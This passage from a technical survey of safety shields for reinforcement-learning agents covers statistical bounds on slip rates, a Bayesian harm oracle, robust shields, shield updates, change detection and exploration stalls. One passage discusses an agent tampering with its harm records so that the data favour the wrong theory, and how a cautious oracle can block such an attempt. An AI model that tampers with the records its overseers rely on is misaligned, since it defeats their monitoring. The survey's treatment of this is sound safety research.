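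The shield also controls which crossings take place. If it closes the ledge after early falls, the robot stops collecting data there, so N depends on the results. A safe ledge with an unlucky start stays closed because no new data can correct its record, while a dangerous ledge with a lucky start stays open until the robot has fallen often enough for the shield to close it. Brorholt and colleagues' Hoeffding estimator divides δ among the transitions but uses the same δ at every update, so its 90% confidence does not cover the whole series of shields. Even for a single update, the estimator ignores the shield's influence on the data.

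The Bayesian guarantee holds however often the shield checks, because the posterior depends on the crossings and their results, not on why the robot stopped. If ledges are drawn from the prior and the shield opens one whenever the posterior probability of exceeding the tolerance is at most 5%, then on average at most 5% of the ledges it opens will exceed the tolerance. If the prior is wrong, this guarantee no longer holds.

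A frequentist can split the error probability over the looks as well as the transitions. With ten planned looks, Clopper–Pearson needs 288 clean crossings instead of 243. If the number of looks has no limit, look number j can receive a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), because these shares add up to 1. The designer should schedule looks by the number of crossings, for example after 300, 600 and 1,200, rather than every 1,000 episodes, because the number of crossings in a fixed number of episodes depends on earlier results. Feng and colleagues instead avoid the problem by never reusing a measurement in a later control cycle.

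Another option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain p at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. It works for any number of looks, and the designer can build one from a prior:

1. For each possible slip rate q, calculate the probability of the observed record if q were the true rate.
2. Average these probabilities over the prior.
3. Divide the average by the probability under q, and reject q once this ratio reaches 1/δ.

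For the true slip rate, the ratio starts at 1, never becomes negative, and always has an expected next value equal to its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The probability that the true rate is never ruled out during the run is therefore at least 1 − δ. This holds even when the shield chooses which crossings to make, because each crossing has the same slip rate regardless of what happened before it.

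With a uniform prior and no slips in N crossings, the procedure rejects a slip rate q once (N + 1)(1 − q)^N falls to δ. At the corrected error level, it rejects every slip rate of 0.05 or more after 344 clean crossings. Clopper–Pearson needs 101 fewer for a single look, but this procedure lets the designer check after every crossing. Splitting the error across planned looks requires fewer clean crossings for up to about 180 looks.

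The Beta(1, 99) prior reduces the requirement from 344 crossings to 255. It cannot open the ledge on its own, because every ratio is 1 before the data arrive. If the prior is badly wrong, the shield takes longer to open the ledge, but the guarantee still holds for every fixed slip rate. A designer can therefore use prior knowledge in this way without relying on it for safety.

### The Bayesian oracle

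*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same fair-game argument to complete theories of the environment. The system starts with a countable list of theories, each of which has a prior probability and predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, even if the data are not independent.

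This result leads to a rule for blocking actions. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then blocks an action if any of the kept theories predicts too much harm. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the system keeps the true theory throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

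The earlier designer knows that the slip rate is either 0.02 or 0.3 and cannot eliminate 0.3 with certainty, but the oracle's rule can still drop it. With equal priors and δ = 0.05, α must be just below 0.025. Each clean crossing multiplies the odds in favour of 0.02 by 0.98/0.7, or 1.4, so the rule drops 0.3 after 11 clean crossings. If the true rate is 0.3, the robot makes 11 clean crossings in a row only about 2% of the time.

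Choosing α is hard because the designer doesn't know which theory is true. Suppose the designer gives the rate of 0.3 a prior probability of 0.001 but sets α just under 0.05, as if 0.02 were certainly the true rate. The rule then drops 0.3 before the first crossing, just as the Beta(1, 99) prior opened the ledge without a trial. To be protected if 0.3 is the true rate, the designer has to set α below 0.00005. The guarantee fails altogether if the true theory is missing from the list.

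Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever's average reward depended on ten unknown yes-or-no features, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. When α was close to 1, the rule rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as simply averaging the predicted harm over the posterior. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005, which is at the low end of the range, where the rule was extremely conservative.

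Computing the posterior and searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory are both unsolved for larger problems. Faulty records of harm are another difficulty. A theory that predicts real harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If the agent can tamper with the records, the data will begin to favour the theory that predicts recorded harm, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues note that with a small enough α, the system keeps both theories until the records first fail. If the true theory treats tampering as harm, the system can then block the first attempt.

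### A robust shield with a guarantee for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals to build a shield with a guarantee for the whole run. For each state, they first compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation, assuming the agent plays as safely as possible and the true probabilities are the worst in their intervals. Each run starts with an allowance equal to the permitted probability of failure.

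Before each action, the agent assigns every possible next state a new allowance at least as large as that state's upper bound. The shield accepts the action if the worst-case average of these allowances is no larger than the current allowance. If the agent chooses at random between actions, the shield also averages over that choice.

The soundness theorem states that if every interval contains the true probability, every policy that follows the shield meets the safety requirement in the real environment. The confidence that the intervals are correct is separate from the probability that the agent stays safe. In the Pacman experiment, for example, the intervals are all correct with 95% confidence, and if they are, the agent avoids the ghost for the whole run with a probability of at least 0.95.

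The theorem requires only correct intervals and an upper bound for the starting state that fits within the initial allowance, so it does not need a known transition graph. In the experiments, the researchers assumed either a known graph or a known minimum transition probability, because a count of zero cannot show that an outcome is impossible. Without the graph, the designer must also divide the error probability among all conceivable transitions. One test environment is a grid with 225 cells and five actions. A known graph has at most 5,625 transitions, since each action can lead to no more than five cells, but without the graph there are 253,125 possible transitions. If an outcome never occurs, lowering the upper bound on its probability to 0.05 takes 241 trials with the graph and 315 without it.

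Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times, then computed the shield once. This avoids the problem of repeated looks at the data, but their experiments therefore don't test a shield that influences the data used to build it.

The researchers compared robust shields with shields that treated observed frequencies as the true probabilities, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shields often missed the required safety level, even where they earned high rewards, as in Pacman. The robust shields met the required level whenever the researchers could construct them. They earned less reward with few samples, but approached the performance of a shield that used the true model as the number of samples grew.

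Fifteen evaluation episodes without a violation show only that the probability of a safe episode is above about 0.82, at 95% confidence. Pooling the three random seeds raises this bound to about 0.94. That is enough for the tasks that required a probability of 0.5, but not for Pacman, which required 0.95, or for one version of the bomb grid, which required 0.99 and would need 299 episodes without a violation. For those two tasks, the claim of safety depends on the theorem.

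### When the schools agree

With enough data, Bayesian and frequentist bounds are nearly the same if the bound is computed only once. After 2,000 crossings with 40 falls, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the slip rate is 0.026 with Clopper–Pearson, 0.026 with a uniform prior and 0.025 with the Beta(1, 99) prior. That prior has about the same weight as 100 crossings, so the 2,000 observed crossings outweigh it.

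Bayesian and frequentist bounds differ most before the first ledge crossings, when the shield must either allow or block them. A designer can compute the bound under several priors and compare the results with the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the shield allows crossing under one prior but blocks it under another, the result depends on the prior, and the designer needs evidence for that prior as strong as the evidence for any other safety assumption.

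## Recomputing the shield while the agent learns

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled a simulator, computed one shield from the samples and kept it. A designer without a simulator gets data only while the agent is acting, and so has to resynthesize the shield repeatedly. Resynthesis means computing a new shield from an updated model and replacing the old one. The error bounds don't determine how often to do this, or what happens to an agent that is halfway through a task when its shield changes.

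### One loop for model, shield and policy

For Brorholt and colleagues' loop, the designer supplies the transition graph, the safety requirement and a few settings. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Start with an untrained policy and set the count of every transition to zero.
2. Before the first episode, and again every u episodes, estimate the transition probabilities from the counts. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities from a model, then works out how safe each action is over the next h steps. The result is the new shield.
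3. At each step, with probability 1 − ε, take the action that the policy rates highest among those the shield allows. With probability ε, pick at random from all the actions, including blocked ones.
4. Add the observed transition to the counts, and use it to update the policy.
5. After the last episode, return the policy, the shield and the model.

By default, u is 1,000 episodes, h is 100 steps, the tolerance θ is 0.05 and ε is 0.05. The shield is robust and uses linearly updating intervals. The policy comes from Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-run reward for each action in each state.

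*Automata Learning meets Shielding* describes an earlier loop that also rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes. The loop started without a transition graph, so the shield needed a rule for actions without data. The shield treated these actions as safe during training and as unsafe in its final version. The agent explored randomly only among actions the shield allowed, which during training included any action without data.

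### Why training violations have no bound

In some states, no action reaches the threshold of 1 − θ. Brorholt and colleagues' fallback rule then allows every action a for which

Q(s, a, h) ≥ (the largest Q in that state) − κ,

where κ is 0.01 by default. The agent therefore always has something to do, but small concessions can add up. Suppose a robot has to walk 50 steps along a slope and then make an unavoidable jump that fails 10% of the time. No action on the slope reaches 0.95, so the fallback applies throughout. At each step, the robot can walk carefully, with no risk, or hurry, with a 1% chance of falling. Hurrying lowers its best chance of surviving from 0.9 to 0.891, which is within κ of the safest choice. Even if the model is exactly right, a robot that hurries all the way fails 46% of the time, compared with 10% for a careful one.

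Random exploration causes further violations. Suppose the robot at the fork can take either the ledge or the long path. Even while the shield blocks the ledge, random exploration sends the robot across it on 2.5% of trips. If the slip rate is 0.3, the robot falls about once every 133 trips throughout training, and lowering θ makes no difference. If the slip rate is 0.02, these random crossings eventually lead the shield to allow the ledge. With the default intervals, this takes about 317 crossings, including six falls, over nearly 13,000 trips.

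The loop therefore reduces violations during training but does not bound them. Removing the fallback and the random actions would still not bound them, because θ limits the risk of a single decision, not of a whole run. By contrast, with a safety budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, Feng and colleagues' method caps the chance of any failure in 10,000 episodes at 0.001, provided the model's assumptions hold.

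### Five environments and 21 configurations

Without a bound, the case for the loop rests on experiments. Brorholt and colleagues ran 21 configurations, 100 times each, across five simulated environments.

| Environment | States | Task and danger |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random, in an aircraft that sometimes ignores instructions |
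| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a stationary predator to a goal, with slips towards it that become likelier nearby |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals of different value among holes, with slips in random directions |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, each 100 steps long |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well, with the riskier ones later, or leave early by an exit |

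Brorholt and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with an oracle shield. All the agents received a penalty for violations, but the reported rewards exclude it. For each final policy, they averaged the reward over 1,000 episodes and computed the probability of an unsafe episode from the true model. The safety figures are therefore exact for each policy, which makes them better evidence than a few evaluation episodes without a crash.

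In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle shield. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, especially in crossroads and gravity, despite the strong penalty for violations. Brorholt and colleagues explain that frequent rewards outweighed the occasional penalty. The learner's discount factor of 0.9 probably also contributed in crossroads. It shrinks a penalty 100 steps away to about 1/38,000 of its size, so raising the penalty is a poor remedy for such a distant danger.

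Safety results were weakest in the aircraft environment, where the default configuration produced a policy that failed in 8.3% of episodes, although θ was 0.05. The shield mostly used the fallback there, so it rarely applied the threshold. Learning how the other plane moves takes more data than learning about a fixed hole. In the other environments, the shield applied the threshold in most cases after one or two updates, except with Hoeffding intervals, which sometimes stayed too wide.

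In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward dropped after 1,000 episodes, when the first update introduced the second shield. Until then, the agent had acted mostly under the fallback, so its table contained high values for routes that the new shield blocked. It effectively had to learn a different environment, and the reward recovered over the following episodes. Such a drop is to be expected and does not by itself indicate a fault.

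The first update also improved the model most. Brorholt and colleagues measured the model's error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. If the shield assumes a slip rate of 0.3 and the true rate is 0.02, the total variation is 0.28. The error averaged over all actions changed little after the first update, because the agent kept visiting the same few places. This is acceptable because learning the exact danger of a route nobody intends to use only causes harm.

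The choice of estimator affected where the agent went. In antlion, robust shields with linearly updating or Hoeffding intervals let the ant reach its goal along a few narrow paths. The single-number estimator with the heavy prior kept the ant near the start almost all the time, so a very cautious prior can restrict the agent more than an interval does. Optimistic shields treated nearly every action as safe from the beginning. This can lead to a safer final policy, as the aircraft task showed earlier, because the agent finds better routes before it settles on one.

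Brorholt and colleagues also tried restricting the agent's random actions to those the shield allowed. Once the shield had allowed one route, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions. This hardly mattered in some environments, where the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity it kept the agent from finding better ones. Exploring outside the shield improved the reward in those two environments, but a designer can accept that only where safety violations are tolerable.

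### How often, and how far ahead

The next table shows the reward and the probability of an unsafe episode for different values of u, the number of episodes between updates. In crossroads, every value of u gave a reward of 5.12 with no unsafe episodes.

| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
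| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

No update frequency is best overall. Frequent updates sharply reduced the reward in antlion but gave the highest rewards in sinkholes. Waiting longer between updates made the policy safer in the aircraft task with almost no loss of reward. In gravity, waiting longer raised the reward but, at 2,000 episodes, also doubled the risk.

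Part of the reason may be that u sets both how often the shield changes and how long the agent acts under the first shield, when the fallback allows most actions. With u = 250, the agent has little time to explore before a strict shield based on limited data confines it to the routes it knows. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, but a designer could by choosing the time of the first update and the later interval independently.

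The horizon had a clearer effect. In gravity, looking further ahead steadily reduced both risk and reward:

| Horizon h | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The learned shield came close to the oracle shield's reward of 19.86 only at h = 50, where its risk was nearly three times the oracle's. So shortening the horizon is not a substitute for better data.

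In crossroads, the agent kept taking the risky road, which had a 40.1% failure rate, until the horizon reached 100 steps. A shield with a tolerance of 0.05 accepted that road at h = 75, so most of the danger must lie more than 75 steps ahead. The horizon should therefore cover the longest delay between a choice the agent cannot undo and its worst consequence. A longer horizon may lower the risk further, but it can also reduce the reward. In gravity, going from 100 to 200 steps cut the failure rate from 4.0% to 1.5% but also cut the reward from 8.27 to 1.24. In aircraft, episodes end after 20 steps, and every horizon of 25 steps or more gave identical results.

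### Traffic that changes

All five environments kept the same probabilities throughout training. In practice, probabilities can change, as when a floor gets wet or a road closes, and old data become misleading. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues point out in *Fear Field* that after a significant change in the dynamics, a shield cannot guarantee safety until its model reflects the change.

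Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) studied this problem at traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*. A central controller chooses which direction gets the green light, and a shield at the junction can override it. The shield minimizes a weighted average of two penalties, one for the imbalance between the queues in the two directions and one for each override, rather than limiting the probability of failure. The results therefore concern performance, but the method for updating the shield would also work for a safety shield.

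The model's state consists of the four queue lengths and the controller's current command. Queues have no upper limit, so the shield uses a finite abstraction that counts each queue only up to a cut-off. The cut-off starts at three cars, and the abstraction treats any longer queue as three. When longer queues occur, the next recomputation raises the cut-off.

Pranger and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities using Dirichlet counts with a forgetting factor λ below 1. Each time they observe an action in a state, they multiply all the counts for that state-action pair by λ and add 1 to the count of the outcome that occurred. In their example, an action has 162 possible outcomes, each with a starting count of 1, and λ is 0.9. After one observation, the observed outcome has a count of 1.9 and each of the others has 0.9. The observed outcome's estimated probability is then 1.9/146.8,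 or about 0.013, roughly twice that of any other outcome.

In the first experiment, the controller gave each direction a green light for 20 seconds in turn. This worked for the first 500 one-second steps, until the east–west road began to carry 65% of the arriving cars. After a setup period of 1,000 steps, the program rebuilt the abstraction and the shield every 500 steps. All the shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, Pranger and colleagues blocked a stretch of highway in a model of Helsinki and shielded six junctions. The shields again cut waiting times by orders of magnitude.

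Shields with a higher penalty for overriding took longer to start helping. With a cut-off of three, the model cannot represent an imbalance of more than three cars, so an override with a high penalty never seems worthwhile. Better probabilities could not have fixed this, because the states were too coarse. The paper defines each update as raising the cut-off to the longest queue observed, but in the reported runs no cut-off rose by more than one car per update, and the busiest road's cut-off did not reach 11 until step 4,500.

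Recomputing the shield was fast. On a laptop processor, synthesis took 0.063 seconds with a cut-off of 4 and 15.5 seconds with a cut-off of 30 (about 1.8 million states). An earlier method that treated the controller as an opponent needed 632 seconds for a cut-off of 9. Pranger and colleagues gained this speed by modelling the controller's commands as random, with probabilities estimated from its behaviour. A controller that is still learning changes its behaviour, so these estimates also go out of date.

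### How much to forget

The traffic experiments used λ = 0.3, which gives the latest observation about 70% of the total weight. Other values made little difference to the waiting times. A shield against rare accidents could not work with such a short memory, because its estimate would jump after every fall and drop back within a few crossings.

With forgetting, the margin of error cannot shrink to zero. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a long record with forgetting factor λ gives the same margin as only (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted observations. Suppose the ledge has had a slip rate of 0.02 for 10,000 crossings, then ice raises it to 0.3. The table shows how a robust shield with δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05 would react on average if the robot keeps crossing while the ledge is open.

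| Memory | Upper bound before the ice | Crossings until the ledge closes | Falls by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crossings weighted equally | 0.032 | About 690 | About 210 |
| λ = 0.999 | 0.047 | 10 | 3 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.107 | The ledge was never open | None |

With λ = 0.999, the bound is so close to the limit that ordinary bad luck often closes a good ledge too. Capping the strengths of Suilen and colleagues' linearly updating intervals has a similar effect.

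Pranger and colleagues' rule discounts old counts only when the same action is repeated in the same state. If the robot stops using the ledge in autumn, the estimate and its apparent confidence are unchanged in January. For safety, the designer should discount by elapsed time, so that the interval widens while the ledge is unused. Old data alone may then lead the shield to block a ledge it had allowed, which is the right response if ice could have formed since the last crossing.

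### A clock or an alarm

A fixed schedule is easy to run and to analyse. It suits updates that allow more actions, because each check of the data needs its own share of the allowed error probability, and the designer can plan those shares in advance. It works badly for learning about ice, because with an update every 1,000 episodes, the robot might cross the ice hundreds of times before the shield changes.

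Pranger and colleagues suggest detecting such changes with a statistical alarm such as CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative. At the ledge, each fall adds ln(0.3/0.02), or 2.7, to the total, and each clean crossing subtracts 0.34. With an alarm level of 7, a jump to a slip rate of 0.3 sets off the alarm after about 12 crossings, including about four falls. While the rate stays at 0.02, false alarms are at least 1,100 crossings apart on average. The shield can keep its long memory and narrow margin, and discard the old counts only after an alarm. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and because the alarm depends on crossings that have already happened, it cannot protect the first robot that steps on the ice.

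The two methods work well together if the designer uses the alarm only to block actions and the schedule to allow them. Wrongly allowing an action can destroy a robot, which is worse than losing some reward to a false alarm. An extra check that can only block actions cannot allow a dangerous one by mistake, so it uses up none of the allowed error probability.

Some changes are predictable, such as forecast bad weather or a planned road closure. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that restricts the allowed actions when it predicts that the environment will change faster than the learner can adapt. In a simulated driving task, it reduced violations mainly in the short periods around each change. Because the method depends on the forecast, it offers little protection against changes that nobody predicted.

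### Replacing a shield without stranding the agent

When the shield is recomputed, the agent may already be in a place that the new shield would not have let it enter. Suppose the robot has crossed the ledge to an outcrop, and the ledge is the only way back. New data then raise the upper bound on the slip rate from 0.047 to 0.06. The new shield blocks the ledge and allows the robot only to stand still, which is safe but leaves it there permanently.

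Brorholt and colleagues replace shields only between episodes, when the agent is back at its starting state, which is the simplest solution for tasks with natural breaks. Feng and colleagues can change their shield at any time because tighter bounds never make its invariant false.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) replace the shield during a run. Their simulated robot drives among unknown, stationary obstacles and sees only a small square around itself, so its shield must change as it moves. Each shield treats everything outside the square as an obstacle. After every step, the program computes a shield for the new view and checks whether the robot's current state lies in that shield's domain, the set of states from which the shield can keep the robot safe forever. If so, the new shield replaces the old one. Otherwise,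 the program keeps the old shield and tries again after the next step.

The old shield remains sound during the wait because the obstacles do not move and the shield keeps the robot inside a region it has already inspected. Corsi and colleagues prove that under this rule the next state is always safe and the robot always has an allowed action. They do not prove that the robot will keep making progress, and in the simulations it sometimes got stuck.

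To make updates fast, the program computes one shield in advance for each cell that might contain an obstacle. At run time, it combines the shields for the cells that actually contain one, keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for example when one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore removes such states, then any states that can no longer avoid them, and so on. Running an old and a new shield side by side requires the same step.

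Across 70 random tasks, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing it from scratch. The simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot could not wait for each update. It could keep using the old shield while the computer finishes the new one, as long as the program then checks the state the robot has reached.

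Keeping the old shield is wrong when new data contradict it. Corsi and colleagues' old shield knows less than the new one, but everything it assumes is still true. A shield that relied on a slip rate below 0.047 has no such excuse once the bound has risen to 0.06. For a shield with learned probabilities, a safer procedure is:

1. Compute the new shield in the background.
2. Check whether the agent can get home from its current state using only actions that pass the new threshold, without the fallback.
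3. If it can, replace the shield.
4. If it cannot, and the old bounds still hold, keep the old shield until the agent reaches a state that passes the check.
5. If the old bounds no longer hold, give control to a backup policy that takes the route home with the lowest worst-case risk.

On the outcrop, the fifth step means either crossing once more, with a risk of up to 0.06, or leaving the robot where it is until someone fetches it. A person should make that choice when writing the backup policy.

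Some shields decide whether to allow an action based on how much risk the run has already used. If such a shield is replaced during a run, the new one must count that risk, or the agent could use the full allowance twice. Heck and colleagues avoid abrupt changes by extending a shield during operation. Each extension permits more behaviour while keeping the limit on the total probability of failure. However, their method requires the true model, and a permissive shield may need a very large record of past situations and choices.

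### What to log

An adaptive shield's log should record which rule allowed each action and which version of the shield was in force. A count of violations is not enough to judge the shield, because two violations may have different causes, and a month without violations may only mean that the agent stayed on one path.

| Measure | How to record it | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Count them separately for actions that passed the threshold, fallback actions and random exploration | More failures after approved actions than the model predicts, which suggests a false bound or a missing transition |
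| Fallback rate | Share of steps on which no action passed the threshold | A rate that stays high after several updates, as in the aircraft task |
| Permissiveness | In a simulator, share of the oracle shield's allowed actions that the learned shield also allows | A share that stops rising while the agent keeps learning |
| Wrong openings | In a simulator, actions that the learned shield allows and the oracle shield blocks | Any that the agent uses often |

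Reward cannot replace the last two measures, because a learned shield may match the oracle's reward by allowing a dangerous shortcut. Outside a simulator, the designer has no oracle shield for comparison, but can compute a robust and an optimistic shield from the same intervals and count the actions on which they disagree. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, then at the same threshold the oracle shield allows every action the robust shield allows and blocks every action the optimistic shield blocks. The two shields therefore disagree on exactly those actions that the data don't yet show should be allowed or blocked.

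## Why a cautious shield can stay closed and how to open it

A cautious shield treats an action with too little data the same as one known to be dangerous. When the robust and optimistic shields disagree about an action, more data on that action would resolve the disagreement, but the robust shield may keep the agent from collecting it. Brorholt and colleagues warn that their loop is not guaranteed to approach the best possible shield, however many episodes it runs, and they saw it fail to do so in practice.

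### The stall

Suppose the robot has never crossed the ledge, and three conditions hold. The robot takes only actions that the shield allows, the long path always passes the threshold, and the shield estimates the ledge's slip rate from crossings of that ledge alone. A robust shield then blocks the ledge for ever:

1. With no crossings on record, the ledge has the widest possible interval, with an upper bound on the slip rate close to 1. Its worst-case probability of staying safe is close to 0, so the shield blocks it.
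2. While the shield blocks the ledge, the robot doesn't cross it, so the count is still zero at the next update.
3. That update may narrow the intervals of other actions, but the ledge keeps the same interval, and the new shield blocks it again.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat at every update, so extra episodes don't open the ledge. The argument doesn't depend on the true slip rate, so even a ledge with a slip rate of one in a million would stay closed. The two-worlds argument applied to learners that must never fail, but this shield keeps the robot off the ledge even though it accepts a 5% risk.

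An action that has been tried only a few times can also stay blocked. Before the first update, Brorholt and colleagues' fallback rule allows most actions, so the robot might cross the ledge 100 times without slipping. With Clopper–Pearson intervals and an error probability of 0.05 shared among 6,400 transitions, the upper bound on the probability of a slip is then 0.117. If the long path now passes the threshold, the update closes the ledge, and the bound stays at 0.117 because the robot no longer crosses the ledge.

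A designer can detect a stall by recording the count of every disputed action at each update. If the agent keeps visiting the state but the count doesn't increase, waiting longer will not help.

### When permissiveness grows

A robust shield opens if the agent samples every relevant action often enough, or if evidence from the actions it already takes also narrows the intervals of those it doesn't. A safe action needs more samples the closer its risk is to the tolerance. At the corrected error level, a ledge with a slip rate of 0.02 typically needs about 900 crossings, including 18 falls. A ledge with a slip rate of 0.04 is also within the tolerance, but typically needs about 9,000 crossings, including 360 falls.

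Convergence theorems usually assume the first condition. The intervals of Suilen and colleagues converge to the true probabilities if the agent samples every transition infinitely often, but the stalled shield keeps the agent from ever visiting the ledge. Suilen and colleagues avoid this problem because they assume free access to samples and explore optimistically. They compute a robust policy from the data but don't use it to collect the data. They note that earlier work did collect data with a robust policy, which can slow learning.

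A designer could force the condition to hold by making the agent try everything forever, but Cohen and colleagues proved, for a much broader class of environments, that such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Even in the simple ledge example, endless trials at a slip rate of 0.02 are certain to produce a fall.

A shield can also become more permissive through computation alone. The step-by-step extensions of Heck and colleagues approach a "saturated" shield, which could not allow anything more without becoming unsafe. These extensions rely on the true model, so they don't help when the problem is a lack of data.

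### Stuck on the worse route

In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft task, a robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it had found early. Such caution can raise the risk. Suppose a robot has two routes and has fallen 120 times in 3,000 logged trips along the first. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its slip rate there is about 0.046, so the shield allows that route. The second route has a true slip rate of 0.01, but the shield blocks it because nobody has tried it. Over the next 10,000 trips, the robot falls about 400 times instead of 100. Each trip also tightens the bound on the first route, making that route look increasingly better than the untried one.

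Testing the second route could be worthwhile on safety grounds alone. If its slip rate were 0.3, the lower bound at the corrected error level would pass 0.05 after about 33 trials, including ten falls, and the designer could stop there. Accepting ten falls to possibly avoid 300 is reasonable if the robot can survive a fall. If one fall would destroy the robot or injure someone, the designer would need one of the safer methods below.

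A designer can look for this problem by comparing the risk of the current route with the best-case risk of each blocked alternative. An experiment is a good option when the familiar route's risk is close to the tolerance and an alternative has hardly any data.

### Random exploration outside the shield

The simplest way to restart data collection is to let some random actions bypass the shield. Brorholt and colleagues do this on 5% of steps, which improved the reward in two of their environments. At that rate, a robot with four actions at the start of the ledge tries the ledge once in 80 visits, so the 243 clean crossings that would open it take about 19,440 visits.

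In those 243 trials, the robot falls 4.9 times on average if the slip rate is 0.02 and 73 times if it is 0.3. Even on the good ledge, where the slip rate is 0.02, the robot completes all 243 crossings without a fall only about 0.7% of the time. The more typical 900 crossings would take 72,000 visits.

If the slip rate is 0.3, about ten falls are enough to show that the ledge is too dangerous, so most of the 73 falls give the designer no useful information. Uniform random exploration continues anyway, at one fall per 267 visits. A better rule excludes any action that even the optimistic shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues also suggest replacing the uniform choice with one that favours under-explored states and actions, which would use fewer trials on familiar ones.

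Random exploration works badly when the good route begins with several blocked actions in a row. With the same settings, the robot takes three particular blocked actions in a row about once in 512,000 attempts. The count for the first action may rise steadily while the count for the third stays at zero, so the designer should check the counts along the whole route. The expected wait is the number of trials still needed divided by the current rate. If it is longer than the planned training run, random exploration is too slow.

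The method also assumes a limit on how bad one mistake can be. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the possible loss grows with an input's distance from familiar ones. If extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, a single careless trial has an infinite expected loss under some reward functions. Making that trial with a small fixed probability doesn't help, because the expected loss is still infinite. Exploration then has to depend on how unfamiliar the input is.

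### Starting with an optimistic shield

Brorholt and colleagues propose, as future work, starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the safety threshold. The optimistic shield lets the robot use the ledge on every visit, so 243 trials take 243 visits instead of 19,440. If the slip rate is 0.3, the shield closes the ledge after about ten falls.

The greater danger is a ledge whose slip rate is only slightly above the tolerance. If the slip rate is 0.08, the lower bound passes the tolerance of 0.05 only after about 1,260 crossings, including about 100 falls. Falls on actions that the optimistic shield allows but the robust shield blocks are therefore the ones to track. A designer can set a limit on these falls in advance and block the action when it is reached, without waiting for the lower bound to pass the tolerance.

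Switching to the robust shield too early causes the stall again. After 500 crossings with ten falls, the upper bound on the slip rate is still above 0.05, so the robust shield closes the ledge and the count stays at 500. Another 400 crossings would probably have kept the ledge open. Basing the switch on the number of trials of each action is safer than basing it on the number of episodes, because an agent can complete many episodes without trying a given action.

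### Allowing an action until danger appears

Two methods from 2022 take optimism further by starting without even a transition graph. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn a model during training and treat untried actions as safe. Their learning algorithm, a variant of RPNI, merges histories that behave alike into the states of a small deterministic model. After a crash in one place, the shield can therefore block similar actions that the agent has never tried.

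Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. Their shield led to the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven. It cut the number by about 77% compared with unshielded learning in a car-racing task, but by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a small grid with two robots. The final policies earned the highest average reward in five tasks and the lowest in the other two, the grid and a sidewalk simulation. In the grid, the final policy avoided undesired behaviour in only 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for the unshielded agent.

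Waga and colleagues suggest that merging had blocked some useful actions along with the harmful ones. Once a mistaken merge blocks a safe action, the agent can't collect the data that would correct the mistake. They point out that their shield may therefore keep the learned model from becoming correct, even in the limit. Their argument for eventual safety covers only the part of the environment that the shield lets the agent explore, and doesn't guarantee that the shield will later allow safe actions it has wrongly blocked.

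An earlier method, safe padding, had the opposite fault because it counted a state as safe only if every action there was safe. It often found no safe action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield. Brorholt and colleagues' fallback rule has a similar effect when every action looks equally dangerous.

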